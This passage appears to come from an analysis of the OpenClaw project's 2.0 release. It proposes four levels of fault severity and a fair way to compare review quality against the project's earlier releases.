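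Rating faults by severity keeps a misaligned button from counting as much as a lost conversation. A project could use four levels, from least to most serious: cosmetic faults, broken features, programs that will not start, and lost or exposed data. Several of the faults in 2.0 belong in the two most serious levels. The number of people affected also matters, but the number of accounts thanked for a fix is a poor measure of how many upgrades failed.

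To tell whether review got worse as the pace rose, OpenClaw would also have to apply these measures to earlier releases. The 106 releases before 2.0 are in the same public history. The fairest comparison would be to group several of them until they contained about 16,000 pull requests, then count the serious faults users reported over the following month.
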